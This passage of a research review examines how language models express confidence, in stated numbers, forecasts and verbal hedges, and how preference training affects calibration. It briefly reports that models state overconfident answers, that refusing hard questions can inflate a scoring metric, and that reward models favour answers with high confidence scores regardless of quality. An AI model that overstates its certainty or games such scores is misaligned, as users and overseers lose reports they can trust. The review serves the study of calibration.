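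Asking for more digits was worse still. When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six pairs they tried, in some cases severely. The extra digits were noise, like those of the fussy speaker in the earlier table.

### Detail that the stated number omits

Some of the missing detail exists inside the model but is lost when it states its confidence as a number. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Its confidence ratings took only eight values, all between 60% and 98%, and over half were exactly 95%. On three other classification tasks it used at most 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and so did both models when they reasoned before answering.

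A user could reach 97.9% accuracy by setting aside the 23.6% of reviews with the lowest confidence and keeping the rest. To reach 98%, the user had to set aside 39.7%, because the confidence numbers were too coarse to allow a threshold in between.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered finer values by using the probability of each digit the model could have written. Suppose it writes 95, but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. The first digit then contributes 87 to the total instead of 90, and the second digit is averaged in the same way. This increased the number of different values from eight to 630 for film reviews, and to as many as 2,227 on another task. The user could now reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the reviews.

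Across the four tasks, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The stated number loses information, but in these tests most of that information was too fine-grained to help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer.

Confidence measured by repeated sampling can be as coarse as a stated number. Merdjanovska and colleagues sampled four answers per case, so on a yes/no question the share agreeing with the most common answer could only be 50%, 75% or 100%. Of the five methods they compared, this one came first when they drew straight lines between the available thresholds, as many researchers do, and last when they gave no credit for thresholds that don't exist. Studies that use intrinsic confidence as a reference need enough samples to avoid a three-valued scale.

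### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events are the closest test of Tversky's claim, since a good forecaster needs to use the whole scale. The most direct evidence would be a count of how many of the numbers models give are multiples of 5 or 10, how many are exactly 50, and how many are close to 0 or 100. Researchers do not appear to have published such a count for current models. They have mostly reported accuracy, with a few summary figures for older models.

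In an early test, *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. On 23 yes/no questions, its Brier score was 0.20, not significantly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The human crowd scored 0.07. Schoenegger and Park suspected that RLHF had drawn GPT-4's forecasts towards 50%. The forecasts were less spread out than the crowd's, but the difference was not significant, and 23 questions were too few to test this properly.

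Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, collected 1,007 forecasts on 31 questions from twelve 2023 models. The forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 99.5%, so the models could use both ends of the scale. The median was 60% and the average 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. This bias towards "yes" raises the numbers models give when they are unsure, and it resembles the tendency of some survey respondents to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests.

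Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) give the fullest description of how models' forecasts are distributed, in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions under 38 different prompts, and collected almost 15,000 forecasts. The median and the most common forecast were both close to 50%. With the plainest prompt, the average forecast was 13 points from 50%, and the averages for the other prompts ranged from 12 to 20 points.

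For comparison, forecasts spread evenly over the scale would average 25 points from the middle, and equal use of 0, 50 and 100 would average 33. These models therefore relied heavily on "maybe" and made little use of the two outer settings. On test questions, models did the reverse and hardly used "maybe".

Part of the clustering was appropriate, because many of the questions asked whether an interest rate, a share price or a temperature would be higher in a week, which is often close to a coin flip. Forecasts on questions from those sources were nearer 50%. One prompt, which included a warning against round numbers, moved the average forecast only slightly further from 50%, and accuracy was, if anything, a little worse.

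Market prices can help show whether cautious forecasts hide real differences between events. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models forecast events after seeing news and the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. For events that went on to happen, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did, and they rarely matched its most extreme forecasts. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely over the whole range. Comparing only events that happened favours the better-informed forecaster, but that doesn't easily explain why models gave less extreme forecasts when the market price they had seen was already close to certainty.

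Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models questions from Metaculus along with news summaries. The models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about events they considered likely. Qwen3-32B was nearly certain about some groups of events that happened only half the time. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, at 0.135.

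Sums of related probabilities can also reveal a pull towards 50%. The chance of A plus the chance of B without A should equal the chance that at least one of them happens. A speaker who answers 50% to every question gives two chances that add up to 100%, but puts the chance that at least one happens at 50%. Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4 and three other early models on sums like this in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They found errors similar to people's, with smaller errors in larger models.

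They also asked each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 50%, where a single fixed "maybe" would have produced steady answers. This is only mild evidence against a fixed "maybe", because averages near 0% or 100% leave less room for variation.

### Forecasting results from 2026

The most recent results depend heavily on how much information the models get. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On about 1,500 questions that the market settled after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Using the overall rate of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every event would have scored 0.216. A calibrated forecaster who said only 25% or 75% would score about 0.19, so scores like these don't require many probability levels.

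Because the Claude models tended to do badly on the same questions, Li and colleagues describe them as converging on "the same hedged predictions". But shared errors don't establish hedging, since models that made the same confident mistakes would also do badly on the same questions. A histogram of the forecasts would have shown whether they were hedged.

Systems that can search for news now forecast about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus with ten professional forecasters, using a score on which 0 means equal performance. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to be significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that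 the Forecasting Research Institute found similar parity in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its ongoing test.

Such accuracy makes it unlikely that the bots use only three settings. If a forecaster's beliefs are spread evenly over the scale, rounding each to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100 adds about 0.02 to the Brier score. That is about the same as the gap in the original results of *ForecastBench* (2024) between the general public (0.121) and superforecasters (0.096), who have the best records in earlier tournaments. A bot limited to three values could match the professionals only if it had noticeably better information than they did. But finer rounding adds so little to the score that accuracy can't show how many levels beyond three the bots use.

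The comparison with people is incomplete for the same reason. In the survey data described earlier, 0, 50 and 100 made up between a quarter and four fifths of answers, depending on the question. Lu notes from earlier research that typical forecasters in forecasting tournaments favour multiples of 10, while superforecasters use single percentage points. There are no equivalent shares for the 2026 models.

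Anyone who counts the different numbers a model gives will have to separate the model's own habits from the effects of the system around it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting agents, uses a prompt that tells the model to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 and never to give 0 or 1 unless the outcome is truly impossible or certain. Many systems also combine several forecasts into one, which produces finer numbers even though the model's judgement is no finer. Lu asked each model for five forecasts per question, and five round answers of 60, 60, 65, 70 and 75 average 66.

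## Studies of the hedges models write in their answers

Users rarely ask a chatbot to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 or to convert a probability into a phrase. Hedges therefore help them judge an answer's reliability only if the model adds them unprompted and uses them in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### Answers from 2023 models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine models from 2023: three from OpenAI, including GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. They gave each model 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU under 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt contained only the question, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other 40 asked the model to show how certain it was, with or without reasoning. They then searched the answers for 76 phrases that express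 certainty (such as "I'm 100% certain") and 105 that express doubt (such as "I'm not sure, maybe"), which they had compiled.

When the prompt contained only the question, almost every answer was a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues give the share of answers with any marker as 5% in their text but 0% in a table. The text is probably right, because the two also disagree about the step-by-step prompts (16% in the text, 3% in the table), and the table's overall average of 57% matches only the 16% figure.

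Across the other 48 prompts, eight of which asked only for reasoning, 20% of answers contained a marker of certainty and 14% a marker of doubt. For the 40 that asked about certainty, the shares were about 24% and 17%. Many other answers contained a marker between certainty and doubt. Six of the nine models expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt, while Claude-2 was more balanced and two of the smaller models expressed doubt more often.

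Answers marked as certain were right 53% of the time and answers marked as doubtful 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The markers therefore carried some information, with an implied AUROC of about 0.60 if they are treated as a two-level rating. They were far off as probabilities, since answers marked as certain were wrong almost half the time. Answers without a marker also matter, because people in the same group's user study relied on them about as often as on answers marked as certain.

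### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

A firm answer can be false and still reflect the model's intrinsic confidence accurately. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, therefore compared the wording of answers with intrinsic confidence instead of accuracy. They call their measure of faithfulness conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, and compute it as follows:

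1. The model answers a question, and a second model, which acts as a judge, extracts the claim from the answer.
2. The researchers sample 20 more answers to the same question. Intrinsic confidence is the share of them that do not contradict the claim.
3. The judge rates the answer's decisiveness, meaning the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone.
4. The answer's faithfulness is 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|.
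5. The researchers sort all the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins, giving each the same weight.

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened and it replies, "It opened in 1932." We take ten further samples instead of 20 to keep the numbers small. Six give 1932, one gives "the early 1930s" and three give 1934. Only the last three contradict the claim, so intrinsic confidence is 0.7. The judge rates the plain statement at 1, so the gap is 0.3 and faithfulness is 0.7.

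If the model had written "I think it opened in 1932" and the judge had rated that at 0.6, the gap would be 0.1 and the faithfulness 0.9. If it had written "It may have been 1932, but I doubt it" and the judge had rated that at 0.2, the faithfulness would be only 0.5, because the measure penalizes too much hedging as well as too little.

The bins prevent easy questions from inflating the score. Without them, a model that always sounded certain would get a score equal to its average intrinsic confidence, which could be 0.9 on questions it knows well. Weighting the bins equally mimics a set of questions on which intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain then has an average gap of 0.5 and scores 0.5.

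Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has no relation to confidence. This is right for a model that always sounds certain, but other unrelated habits score higher:

| Habit | Average gap | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Always sounds certain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sounds either certain or certain of the opposite, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness falls anywhere from 0 to 1, at random | 0.33 | 0.67 |
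| Always sounds 50% sure | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always matches intrinsic confidence | 0 | 1.00 |

A model could therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by adding "perhaps" to every answer, which would not help readers decide which answers to check. To find out whether the hedges are in the right places, researchers also need to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with intrinsic confidence.

### Faithfulness by default and on request

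Yona and her co-authors tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on questions from real users and on questions about obscure people and things. By default, none of the models hedged, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When prompted to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on the questions about obscure subjects, but only 0.53 when the prompt also included examples of good hedging. GPT-4 scored 0.63 with the examples, and every other combination scored below 0.6.

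Even in two of the best-scoring combinations, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with intrinsic confidence. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated others firmly even though their samples disagreed. Asking the models for less specific answers when uncertain, such as a decade instead of a year, had almost no effect on the scores.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten question sets, including mathematics and science. When the models were not asked to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their answers often sounded fully certain even when repeated samples disagreed widely. With the best of several short prompts for each question set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. This comparison favors the prompts, because the researchers picked the best ones after seeing the results. The wording of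 the request made little difference.

For 14 of the 16 models, Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between average decisiveness and average intrinsic confidence across question sets. Much of the improvement in faithfulness scores may therefore come from more hedging overall. Their own method, which uses longer instructions that tell the model to reflect on its confidence, raised the scores by up to 61%, but much of that gain may also come from more hedging rather than better-placed hedges.

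They also tested the judge by adding known hedges to 300 answers. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of the same hedges when it used the 2024 instructions, and 0.67 when it used their own. The low correlation casts doubt on the 2024 scores for hedged answers, but it matters little for the default results, because those answers contained no hedges.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report that leading models usually score 0.5 to 0.7, and conclude that the models' wording is only weakly aligned with their intrinsic confidence. A model could score 0.75, above this whole range, by sounding half sure of everything. They warn that uniform hedging gives readers no signal.

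### Do hedges predict which answers are right?

A reader usually cares more about whether an answer is right than about whether the model would repeat it. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' hedges match the correctness of their answers. They asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to write answers at several levels of confidence, and paid people to rate how confident 10,000 of these answers sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. They then trained a small language model, which they call a mapper, to predict the ratings.

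On test phrases, the mapper was typically off by about 7 points, while GPT-5, using the judge instructions from the 2024 faithfulness study, was off by about 17. But the test made small errors easier to achieve, because the researchers discarded about three quarters of the ratings as too far from the average for the intended level of confidence. They then tested the mapper only on phrases that still had at least three ratings, which removed many of the phrases on which readers disagreed.

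Tao and colleagues used the mapper to score ten models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. They ran each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that also asked it to hedge when uncertain. The table shows results for seven of the ten, along with the AUROC of the numerical confidence the models stated when asked.

| Model | AUROC, default wording | AUROC, asked to hedge | AUROC, stated number | Calibration error, default wording | Calibration error, asked to hedge |
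|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

For six of the ten models, the default wording separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. Asking for hedges improved both measures for every model. The same was true on two easier question sets, where the researchers tested GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B.

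The request barely helped GPT-5, although its stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. It had useful information about its accuracy that its wording did not convey. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its numbers were not.

The relatively high default scores of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano may come from refusals. When computing AUROC, the researchers counted "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence, so a model can score well by refusing the questions it would get wrong and answering the rest without hedging. GPT-5 mini answered only about 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so it had many chances to raise its score by refusing. On the two easier sets, GPT-5 mini's default AUROC was only 0.54 and 0.57.

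Refusals may also explain part of the improvement seen when models are asked to hedge. In the 2024 faithfulness study, asking models to hedge raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 1% to 10%. Refusals can't explain the better calibration, which Tao and her co-authors measured without them. But a model that is usually wrong can become better calibrated simply by sounding less certain overall, and these models were wrong most of the time on SimpleQA.

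Reasoning before answering seems to improve hedging. GPT-5 hedged better, both by default and when asked to, with its normal amount of reasoning (roughly 1,000 tokens per question) than with the minimum amount.

### Fitting a value to each hedge

Scoring hedges by how people interpret them could understate how informative they are. If a model's answers were right 90% of the time when it wrote "probably" and 60% of the time when it wrote "I believe", someone who knew this could use the hedges to judge how likely an answer was to be right, even though people read the two phrases as nearly the same.

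Duan and colleagues tested both ways of reading hedges. They first used data from four earlier publications to make a table of the numerical values people give to 115 markers, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99. Their prompts supplied the list of markers and asked models to include them in their answers, so the results cover only hedging that was requested. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 used a wider range of markers than two small Llama models.

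As with numbers, a model can use varied hedges without distinguishing many levels of likelihood, so the researchers checked whether the values people assigned predicted which answers were right. The AUROC was above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on the mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones.

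Their method, VOCAL, ignores the human values and learns a new value for each marker from about 300 questions per set with known answers. An answer's confidence c is the average value of the markers in it, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. VOCAL chooses the values that minimize the average of

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

This is the logarithmic score. For a marker that always appears alone, the best value is the share of answers containing it that are right, so a phrase that appears in 20 answers, 17 of them right, gets 0.85. VOCAL also pulls the values of similarly worded markers towards each other, to make the values of rare phrases more stable.

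With the learned values, GPT-4o's AUROC on the mathematics problems rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. In six other comparisons VOCAL scored between 0.57 and 0.72, and in five of them it beat two methods that use the token probabilities of a single answer. Values learned from one model also worked on others, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on a set of science questions. This suggests that the models hedge in some of the same ways.

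The individual values are much less trustworthy. For GPT-4o on the science questions, VOCAL gave "almost certain" 0.68, "very likely" 0.36 and "likely" 0. A value of 0 would mean that practically every answer containing "likely" was wrong. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "likely" got 0.997 and "highly likely" got 0.008. Eight of GPT-4o's phrases also have exactly the same value, 0.355, and some of them, such as "because" and "closely tied", don't express likelihood at all. This is most plausibly because many phrases appeared in only a handful of answers. The values are too noisy to show that "very likely" means "uncertain", the possibility raised in the paper's title.

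Hedges that models write on request carry information about correctness, but a model could reach AUROCs of this size with only a few grades. The 2023 models' markers of certainty and doubt, treated as two levels, already imply an AUROC of about 0.60. A model that marked as certain 80% of its right answers and 36% of its wrong ones, and marked the rest as doubtful, would reach 0.72. To show that models use finer grades, researchers would have to find that accuracy rises steadily across several groups of hedges, with enough answers in each group. Duan et al. describe verbal markers as giving only coarse signals.

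### Hedges in seven languages

Almost all of this work is on English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 80 hedged answers from GPT-5 mini in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Between seven and ten people per language gave the lowest and highest confidence each answer seemed to express.

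The average gap between the two bounds was 23 points in English and ranged from 22 in Italian to 29 in Hindi. At that width, only about four hedges fit on the scale without their ranges overlapping. So even a model that chose its hedges perfectly could convey only a few clearly separate levels of likelihood to a single reader, and different readers would draw the boundaries in different places.

The raters' values also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest hedges as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones as less confident. Some of this difference may come from the phrases GPT-5 mini chose in each language, since the groups were not rating the same words.

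Terranova and colleagues then asked 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions and hedge their answers. They treated each hedge as a range of probabilities. On average, the hedges were better calibrated than the percentages the same models stated, but worse than both the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options and the agreement among ten repeated answers. Some of the confidence the models expressed was below 25%, which is too low for questions with four options.

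The ranking depended on the format. When a subset of the models answered without seeing the options, hedges had a slightly lower calibration error than token probabilities (0.49 against 0.54), though both errors are very large. The token probabilities of a free-form answer depend partly on how natural the phrasing is, so they are a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

Asking for a hedge also worsened the calibration of the token probabilities for the options. Their calibration error was 0.11 when the models only chose an answer, and 0.28 when they also had to express their confidence in words after seeing examples.

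Overall, the models were best calibrated in English, and the difference was significant for every language except French. Part of the gap remained after the researchers accounted for the models' lower accuracy in other languages. The models were fairly small, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

### Which pattern ordinary answers fit

By default, most of the models in these studies fit the near-certainty pattern. They state their answers plainly whether or not repeated samples agree, so their wording is a poor guide to which answers are right. They rarely express Tversky's "maybe". GPT-5 mini may be closer to the threshold pattern on hard questions, where it seems to decline some and answer the rest plainly, but the published scores don't separate refusals from hedges well enough to confirm this.

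When asked to hedge, models use "maybe" again, usually along with markers of certainty and phrases in between. These hedges help predict which answers are right in several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, but add almost no information in GPT-5. The evidence supports at least two informative levels of likelihood when models are asked to hedge, and leaves open whether there are more. As in the tests of confidence ratings, the questions had known answers, so models had little occasion to express Tversky's "not gonna happen".

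## Comparisons of models before and after training on human preferences

Most models answer without hedging unless someone asks them to hedge, and many researchers blame RLHF. This training could make a model hedge less often, give less accurate probabilities, or use fewer levels of likelihood, and these effects are separate. For example, a model that stops writing "I think" may still give well-calibrated numbers when asked, and a model that adds 10 points to every rating changes its calibration but keeps almost all of its levels.

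### Markers of doubt and certainty

Zhou and colleagues also gave their prompts to earlier versions of some of the models they studied. They used three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model (davinci), a version fine-tuned on sample answers (text-davinci-002) and a version trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003). They also compared the LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions, which had gone through both kinds of training. The base and fine-tuned models produced more markers of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF models produced more markers of certainty.

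The GPT-3 comparison is more informative because it includes a middle stage, fine-tuning. The reversal came after that stage, which points to RLHF as the cause rather than learning the question-and-answer format. But the comparison covers only one family of models from 2023 or earlier. The reversal also isn't universal, since the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B still expressed doubt more often than certainty in the main experiment.

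Nearly all of the prompts asked for markers of certainty or doubt, or at least for step-by-step reasoning. The comparison therefore shows which markers the models tended to use, mostly when asked for them. It doesn't show how much RLHF reduces hedging in ordinary answers.

Base models also write a different kind of text than models trained on human preferences. Lambert shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant breeding. Hedges in such text may reflect imitation of web pages more than uncertainty about the answer.

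### What reward models and raters prefer

To find out why RLHF might have this effect, Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions about capital cities with replies consisting of an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, markers of certainty 0.82 and markers of doubt −1.86.

Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores predicts how often a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

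P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

On that scale, the gap between the average scores for certainty and doubt implies that a rater would prefer certainty about 93% of the time. The gap between plain statements and certainty is larger, corresponding to a preference about 96% of the time. This reward model is small by current standards, and reward models don't usually score bare opening phrases, so newer ones may score full answers differently.

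The preferences in the training data were much weaker. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train the reward model for the same markers. Markers of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Markers of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons with text containing markers of certainty, raters chose plain text 9% more often and text with markers of doubt 8% less often.

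The raters therefore disfavoured doubt but did not favour emphatic certainty, since phrases like "I'm certain" seem to have counted slightly against an answer. This differs from a common account of RLHF, which *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), an essay with no new data, summarises as "fluency and confidence are rewarded; epistemic restraint is penalized." The preference data fit the claim about restraint. They fit the claim about confidence only if plain statements count as confident, which is how they sound to readers according to the user study mentioned earlier.

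Even the penalty for doubt may exist because hedged texts are worse on average, not because raters are biased against doubt. Writers and models hedge more when they are likely to be wrong. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, answers marked as doubtful were wrong more often than answers marked as certain, so raters who rejected hedged texts may have been rejecting errors. To show a bias against doubt, a study would have to compare answers that differ only in the hedge.

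In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of controlled comparison with numerical confidence scores. They took answers from RewardBench, a test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and added a line giving a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one for its prompt. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer the low one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

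These results show that reward models are biased, but not that people are. As Leng and colleagues note, ordinary preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn the bias from raters' reactions to them. They may have treated "Confidence: 9" as something like a good grade. The experiment also didn't test whether reward models prefer an answer with a high confidence score to the same answer with no score, which would be the numerical equivalent of comparing "I'm certain" with a plain statement.

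### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a separate explanation for overconfident answers, based on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average by answering and none by declining, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero.

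Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know and about 70 if it guesses. Even guessing a birthday, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

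Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2 by mistake). A model that is 80% sure then expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2.

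This argument explains why models seldom decline to answer, but it doesn't fully explain why they seldom hedge. If the grader looks only at the date, "I think it opened in 1932" gets the same score as "It opened in 1932", so right-or-wrong grading neither encourages nor discourages hedging. The proposed fix would encourage the threshold pattern described earlier, in which the model either answers plainly or says it doesn't know.

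### Calibration before and after training

The best-known evidence that training harms calibration is a pair of plots from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots show the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options A to D on multiple-choice questions. These probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Lost knowledge is unlikely to be the cause, because OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams.

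Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model should be roughly calibrated. Pretraining uses a form of the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model gave too much probability to a whole group of likely texts, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, so a well-trained model should have little of this error. Training on preferences uses a different objective, which does not correct such errors.

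The GPT-4 plots concern the probabilities of answer letters, which users never see. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also tested the confidence that models state. It compared the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, running each post-trained version both with a plain prompt and in the chat format. The table gives the average calibration error over the six models.

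| How the researchers measured confidence | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training made all four measures worse, and most of the decline appeared even without the chat format. Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models.

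The researchers asked about all four options for every question, including the three wrong ones. Low confidence was therefore the right reply three quarters of the time, which makes the study a rare test of the low end of the confidence scale. If the post-trained models were overconfident at every level, their error of 0.61 in the chat format means they gave each option about 86% on average, and their confidence in the four options would add up to well over 300%. The same calculation gives about 64% per option for the base models, so they too made little use of low numbers.

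The chat format accounts for some of this. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average than when they presented the same answer as the user's. On the verbal scale, the difference was 27 points. In a conversation, a model rates an answer it appears to have just given, which seems to raise the confidence it states.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found a different result for stated confidence. It compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence was higher after post-training in all nine comparisons. On grade-school science questions, Llama's stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82%. The calibration of answer probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons,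 as in the other study, but the calibration of stated confidence improved in six.

Training raised the models' confidence ratings in both studies. The effects on calibration probably differed because the studies used different sets of answers. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer each model had picked, which was usually right. Several base models had been underconfident about these answers, so higher ratings matched their accuracy better. The same increase makes calibration worse when most of the answers are wrong.

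A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when its individual ratings are poor. After post-training, Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 69% on MMLU and answered 72% of the questions correctly, but its calibration error was 0.30. Its ratings were too high for some groups of answers and too low for others.

### Which stage does the damage

Post-training includes stages other than RLHF, so a difference between a base model and its chat version may not be due to RLHF. To separate the effects of these stages, researchers need versions of the same model saved between them.

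*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured how well the distribution of a model's answers, grouped by meaning, matched their accuracy in three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version fine-tuned on sample answers were better calibrated than the third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization. That method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The result suggests that preference training worsened calibration, which fits the theory, because the first two training stages use a proper scoring rule and the third doesn't.

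*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a less selective effect in Olmo2, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of post-training. On trivia questions with free-form answers, every post-trained version was less well calibrated than the base model. A third study, *SupportCal* (2026), found that base models were also generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on medical exam questions.

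Preference training therefore seems to harm calibration, but it isn't the only stage that does. All three studies used the models' probabilities or repeated answers, so they don't show which stage changed the models' wording or their stated numbers.

### Do models lose levels?

No published study appears to count how many different confidence levels a model uses before and after preference training. In the closest comparison, Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. One pair was a Llama 3 8B model before and after RLHF, and the other was Tulu 2 7B before and after direct preference optimization. The models spread their ratings over more of the scale before preference training than after it, when they mostly used the top few values.

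This is the clearest sign that preference training removes levels, but the lost levels may have carried little information. In their main experiments, Leng and colleagues measured how well the ratings of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separated right answers from wrong ones. Across six question sets and two styles of prompt, the AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 before standard RLHF and from 0.49 to 0.68 after it. The ratings separated the answers poorly at both stages, so some of the earlier variety was probably noise.

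In the same experiments, Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons after standard RLHF, although Leng and colleagues write that standard RLHF made calibration worse. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, mainly because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. These figures are consistent with confidence ratings close to 100% both before and after training. For Mistral-7B without step-by-step reasoning, the error rose on five of six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

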